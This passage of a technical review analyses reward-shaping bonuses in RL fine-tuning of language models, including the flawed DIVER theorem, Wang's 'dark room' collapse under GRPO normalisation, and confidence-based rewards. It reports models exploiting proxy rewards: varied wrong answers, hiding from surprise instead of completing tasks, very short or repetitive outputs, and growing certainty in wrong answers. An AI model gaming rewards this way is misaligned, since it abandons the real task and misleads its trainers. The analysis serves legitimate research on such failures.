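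Hu and colleagues treat the diversity d as a potential, so each token receives a reward of γd(s′) − d(s). Without discounting, these rewards add up to d(o) − d(q), where q is the prompt and o is the finished response. Hu and colleagues set d(q) to zero, so the total is d(o), and the program adds λd(o) to the task reward. They present this as an advantage because the program never computes the diversity of a partial response.

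But the final potential should have been zero. Because it isn't, the response keeps its whole diversity score, as it would with an ordinary bonus. The proof subtracts λd(s) from the value of every state, which would give a finished response o a value of −λd(o). Its value must instead be zero, because no rewards follow it. The potential form doesn't exclude any bonus here anyway, because a designer can write any bonus that way, as with training histories.

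With λ = 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 receives a reward of 1.8, while a correct one with a diversity of 0.3 receives 1.6, although the theorem is supposed to hold for any constant λ. DIVER can influence training only because its shaping rewards do not cancel. Correcting the final potential would restore the guarantee, but every response would then have the same shaping total, and the bonus would have no effect under GRPO.

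### Safeguards and results

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still over-exploit the bonus and neglect correctness, because diversity is much easier to achieve on hard problems. They therefore cap the diversity score at 0.65, start λ at 0.1 and lower it during training, and give the bonus only to correct responses.

When Hu and colleagues rewarded diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, instead of only in correct ones, test accuracy fell sharply and responses became extremely long. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

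This failure does not follow from the error in the theorem. If λ is 0.1, turning a wrong response into a correct one raises the task reward by 1 and lowers the bonuses by at most 0.2, including its effect on the diversity of the other responses. A model that could answer every prompt would therefore still do best by answering correctly. For a model that must trade accuracy against variety, the bonus could offset a loss of at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on the training prompts. A larger loss would mean that training had failed to find the best policy for the composite return. With the cap and the restriction to correct responses, the bonus could offset a loss of at most about 6% of the model's accuracy.

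With all its safeguards, DIVER outperformed GRPO, which had no diversity bonus. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training setting | GRPO | DIVER |
|---|---|---|
| Eight responses per prompt, temperature 1.0 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Four responses per prompt | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 39.5 | 42.8 |

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens during training. DIVER led by 2 to 3 points in all three settings, and by 1.3 to 1.7 points on four other models. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, DIVER solved 26, GRPO 23 and the original model 24, so DIVER's lead there was only two or three problems.

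These gains may not come from greater diversity. In a separate comparison, DIVER's responses had a textual diversity of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for GRPO without the bonus. Hu and colleagues consider some of GRPO's variety unproductive randomness, which would fit a bonus that favours unusual responses only when they are correct.

### When dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small reward

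Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured how a bonus with a tiny total can ruin training. He trained language models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Attempts were made in groups of four, with up to 50 steps each. Success earned a task reward of 10. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step.

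These bonuses telescope, so their total over an episode lies between −0.1 and 0.1. But every run failed if it kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation throughout training. In ALFWorld, the models reached perfect prediction accuracy but a success rate of about zero, because they learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened until time ran out. This is the reverse of the noisy television problem, and Wang names it after the "dark room", a thought experiment about an agent that avoids surprise by retreating to an empty corner.

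If all attempts at a task fail, their task rewards are equal and they differ only by small amounts in the bonus. Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.022, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which are as large as those for real successes and failures. Reducing the weight on the bonus tenfold leaves the advantages unchanged because the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold. Wang confirmed this with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which gave final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%.

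His program strengthened the effect by computing the average and standard deviation over all the individual steps in a group (up to 200). The changes in accuracy cancel over an episode, but the program rescaled them before they could cancel.

| Training with the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Usual GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| Usual GRPO, with bonus | 1.0% |
| No division by the standard deviation, with bonus | 51.6% |
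| No division by the standard deviation, no bonus | 52.6% |
| Usual GRPO, with bonus, all-failed groups removed | 39.6% |

Wang points out that the 1999 theorem does not cover this reward, because the potential depends on the model's own predictions. One could treat the predictions as part of the history, but the final potential would still not be zero. Neither gap can explain the collapse, because two policies can differ by at most 0.2 in their total bonus. A policy with the highest composite return could therefore sacrifice at most 2 percentage points of success, but the models lost almost 50 points. Their composite return fell along with their task return, so the collapse came from the update rule, which had moved the models toward policies that earned less reward.

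The study is a single-author preprint, and Wang ran many of its settings only once, with a quarter of the usual amount of training. The standard error of a success rate is about 3.4 points, so the 1-point difference between the two runs without division could easily be chance. The collapse is far larger than this error, and Wang saw it in models of three sizes.

As long as the bonus dominates the differences within a group, lowering its weight changes almost nothing until the weight is practically zero. When Wang gradually reduced the weight, the model began to fail while the weight was still about 0.07, and it did not recover after the weight reached zero. A faster schedule that removed the bonus before the decline began gave a final success rate of 40.1%.

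The same magnification can occur in DIVER on easy prompts. If all eight responses are correct, their rewards differ only in the diversity bonus, and GRPO scales these differences up to full size whatever λ is. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found similar accuracy across a range of λ values.

### Bonuses for correct answers only

*ExTra* (2026) proposes adding the novelty bonus after GRPO has normalised the task rewards, so that the bonus keeps its chosen size and does not distort the contribution of correctness. Like DIVER, the method gives the bonus only to correct responses, which removes the incentive to produce varied mistakes. The bonus can spread the model's successes over more kinds of solution, but it is zero when every response is wrong, so it cannot lead the model to its first success on a hard prompt. *ExTra* uses a separate mechanism for those prompts.

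*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct responses, and measures how unlikely they are under a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning. The model being trained therefore cannot alter the rule that sets its bonus. In small pilot runs, variants that added entropy to the advantage performed worse than the baseline. These runs were meant for choosing a method, so they are only weak evidence about entropy bonuses in general.

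Designers can also keep the exploring model separate from the one they intend to use. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) does this with an RND bonus computed from the language model's internal activity. Even with very large weights on the bonus, the separate student model did better than the original model.

Some tasks may not need a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training on correct answers alone extended the model's abilities further than training with the bonus, but a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

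### Rewards for the model's own confidence

Some methods replace the task reward, usually because nobody has the correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five replacement rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of the group, and the other four reward the model's confidence in different ways.

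No guarantee about optimal policies applies here, because the reward contains no task reward to preserve. A model that always gives the same answer gets the full majority reward, whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues show that training strengthens whichever answer is already most common. If that answer has probability p, fully optimising one round raises it to at most

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

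where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% can rise to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Under their assumptions, including that the majority answer never changes, the probability approaches 100%.

In the experiments, training on the majority reward at first worked as well as training on correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

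He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was right, and only made the model more confident in it. Unlike Wang's models, these models were maximising their reward, so more training or a better algorithm would only make them more certain of their mistakes. Tuning delayed the decline, but even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. On small datasets, the model avoided collapse even when all its initial answers were wrong.
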